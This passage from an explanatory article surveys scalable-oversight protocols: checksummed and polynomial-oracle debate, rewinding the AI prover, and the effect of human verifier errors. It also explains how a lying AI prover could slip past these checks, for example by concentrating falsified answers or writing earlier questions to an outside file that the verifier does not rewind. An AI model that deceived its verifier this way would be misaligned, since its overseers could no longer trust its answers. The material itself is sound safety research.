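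Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that works against liars with unlimited computing power. It divides the program's questions into levels, where each question can depend only on answers from earlier levels. Unless Alice is committed to her first-level answers, she could use one version of them to defend the output and another to explain where the second-level questions came from.

To prevent this, she starts by sending a checksum for each level. This is a short summary with the property that no two lists close to the correct one have the same checksum. Suppose that the correct answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and that Alice can change at most one without making the list too inaccurate. Two sums are enough for the checksum:

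| Alice's list | Sum | Sum with each answer multiplied by its position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

If Alice sends 2 and 7, she has to stick to the second list, because none of the others fit. The verifier doesn't need to know the correct answers for this to work. It then works backwards from the output to the original question, checking a sample of answers at each level.

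The table compares the protocols. Here d is the number of levels, and σ sets the error. In the first two rows, a liar succeeds with probability at most 2^−σ.

| Setting | Verifier's oracle queries | Liar's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | O(σ/ε) | unlimited |
| Robust, d levels, with checksums | O(σd/ε), times logarithmic factors | unlimited |
| Robust, any number of levels, with a hash | O(1/ε) | polynomial time |
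| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | polynomial time |

In the first two rows, the verifier's computing time also grows with the number of questions in the program. With a billion questions and an ε of 1%, the verifier takes at least on the order of ten million steps. Doubly-efficient debate with fixed answers avoids nearly all of this growth and doesn't require robustness.

### Oracles that are polynomials

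The last protocol in the table works for computations that aren't robust, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, defined at numbers like 37 as well as 0 and 1. Alice commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the program's questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random number u, gets G(u) and F(u) from Alice, and asks the oracle for its value at G(u). If any encoded answer is false, F(u) will almost certainly differ from the oracle's reply, for the same reason Alice's false formulas failed in the switch example.

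Chen and colleagues suggest using this protocol for databases, such as the web. Any table of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a polynomial. For a table with two entries, a and b, the polynomial is a + (b − a)x, which equals a at 0, b at 1, and 37b − 36a at 37. The value at 37 depends on both entries, and in a larger table such a value would generally depend on all of them, so someone the verifier trusts has to process the whole database to compute it.

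A person can't answer them, so this protocol doesn't solve the problem of human judgement. Chen and colleagues describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### How robustness compares with stability

Robustness is closely related to ρ-stability, which limits how much errors about subclaims can affect the main claim. Suppose a step in an argument has q subclaims, and its answer survives any share ε of errors among them. Then the answer can be wrong only when more than εq subclaims are wrong. If this happens with probability P, the average number of wrong subclaims is at least Pεq. But if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the average is at most pq. So

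Pεq ≤ pq, and therefore P ≤ p/ε.

The step's ρ is thus at most 1/ε, even if its subclaims tend to fail together.

The reverse doesn't hold. If a claim lists 100 witnesses but depends on only one of them, its ρ is 1, yet a single error can overturn it. A debater who knows that this witness is lying can direct the debate to that witness's testimony, while a random check has a 1% chance of choosing it.

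Chen and colleagues' condition also applies to the whole computation, so it becomes harder to meet as an argument gets deeper. In the earlier argument, every claim rests on 90 studies, 60 of which support it. Reversing one claim takes 15 errors, or a sixth of the studies. With five splits, reversing the main claim takes 15⁵ errors among 90⁵ entries, or 1 in 7,776. The verifier needs about 23,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding an error, which is far fewer than the 5.9 billion entries but more than the roughly 3,100 debates that Li and colleagues' protocol needs for the same confidence.

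Prover-estimator debate returns no answer when stability fails, as Buhl and colleagues note, but a lie can pass random checks when robustness fails. Suppose a program takes a majority vote of a million people, and 500,500 of them say "no". Alice can reverse the result by changing 501 answers, and 300 random checks would catch her only 14% of the time.

For a simple vote, the verifier can avoid this by requiring a clear margin. If it accepts "yes" only when Alice's list shows at least 52% in favour, she has to falsify at least 2% of the answers whenever the true majority is "no". But then she can't prove a true "yes" that won with 51%.

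### Asking more people does not always help

Chen and colleagues think developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works when the whole computation is one large vote, but not for the long legal contract, which is also their motivating example, because every passage has to be correct.

Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages, one of them bad, and the program asks one person about each. Alice can hide the problem by changing one answer, and the verifier has to check 950 of the 1,000 answers for a 95% chance of catching her. Now suppose the program asks eleven people about each passage and takes the majority. Alice has to change six answers, but there are now 11,000, and the verifier has to check about 4,300 of them for the same chance of catching her.

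Majority voting protects each passage against random mistakes, but a liar can put all her false answers in one place. Chen and colleagues list a formal theory of robustness through redundancy as an open problem, along with finding out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

They also leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to do. Their verifier has to know the program and lacks only the time to run it. As in refereed delegation, the fixed program rules out obfuscated arguments, but it also limits the method to questions that someone has already written a program to answer.

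### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method. The prover is an AI model running on the verifier's computer, so the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask another. As with the copies in cross-examination, Alice has no record of the verifier's other questions, so she can't adapt her answers to them.

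Here the verifier chooses questions at random, whereas in cross-examination Bob had to choose good ones. For robust computations, the method needs O(1/ε) oracle queries to keep a liar's chance of success below a third. It needs no hash function and works even if the liar has unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues think it may be unwise to rely on cryptographic assumptions while AI systems are finding new ways to attack them.

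They tested the method on MNIST, the handwritten digits used in the 2018 debate experiment. Their program showed a digit classifier many random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier had to check a median of between 74 and 80 of them. Its chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in a trillion.

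The test shows that the method can save a great many queries, but the conditions were favourable. The computation was one large vote, and the researchers chose 50 images for which the vote was both correct and robust. They measured robustness by looking at all the classifier's answers, which in practice would defeat the purpose of saving queries. The reported runs used only honest provers, so they measured the protocol's overhead but not how well it detects dishonest provers. At the largest sizes, running the prover took about 60 times as long as running the program directly.

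The security guarantee also fails if Alice can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an agent that can write to an outside file could record earlier questions there and use them to adjust its later answers.

### Honest mistakes

In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a single prover whose human verifier can make mistakes. They point out that each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the model and the person together handle each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim passes ten checks about 90% of the time, but 300 checks only about 5%.

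An honest Alice faces the same problem if she predicts human answers imperfectly. When 1% of her predictions are wrong, she passes 300 random checks only about 5% of the time, because the verifier rejects her at the first mismatch. A liar who falsifies 1% of the answers has the same chance of passing, so these checks can't distinguish the two.

The verifier could tolerate some mismatches if the computation were robust to more errors than an honest Alice makes. Suppose the computation still gives the right result when up to 5% of the answers are wrong, and Alice gets 1% wrong. In 300 checks, she would average about three mismatches, while a liar would have to falsify enough answers to average about fifteen. If the verifier allowed up to eight, it would wrongly reject Alice less than 1% of the time and wrongly accept the liar less than 4% of the time. The published protocols don't include such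 an allowance, so they require an honest prover who predicts people's answers almost perfectly.
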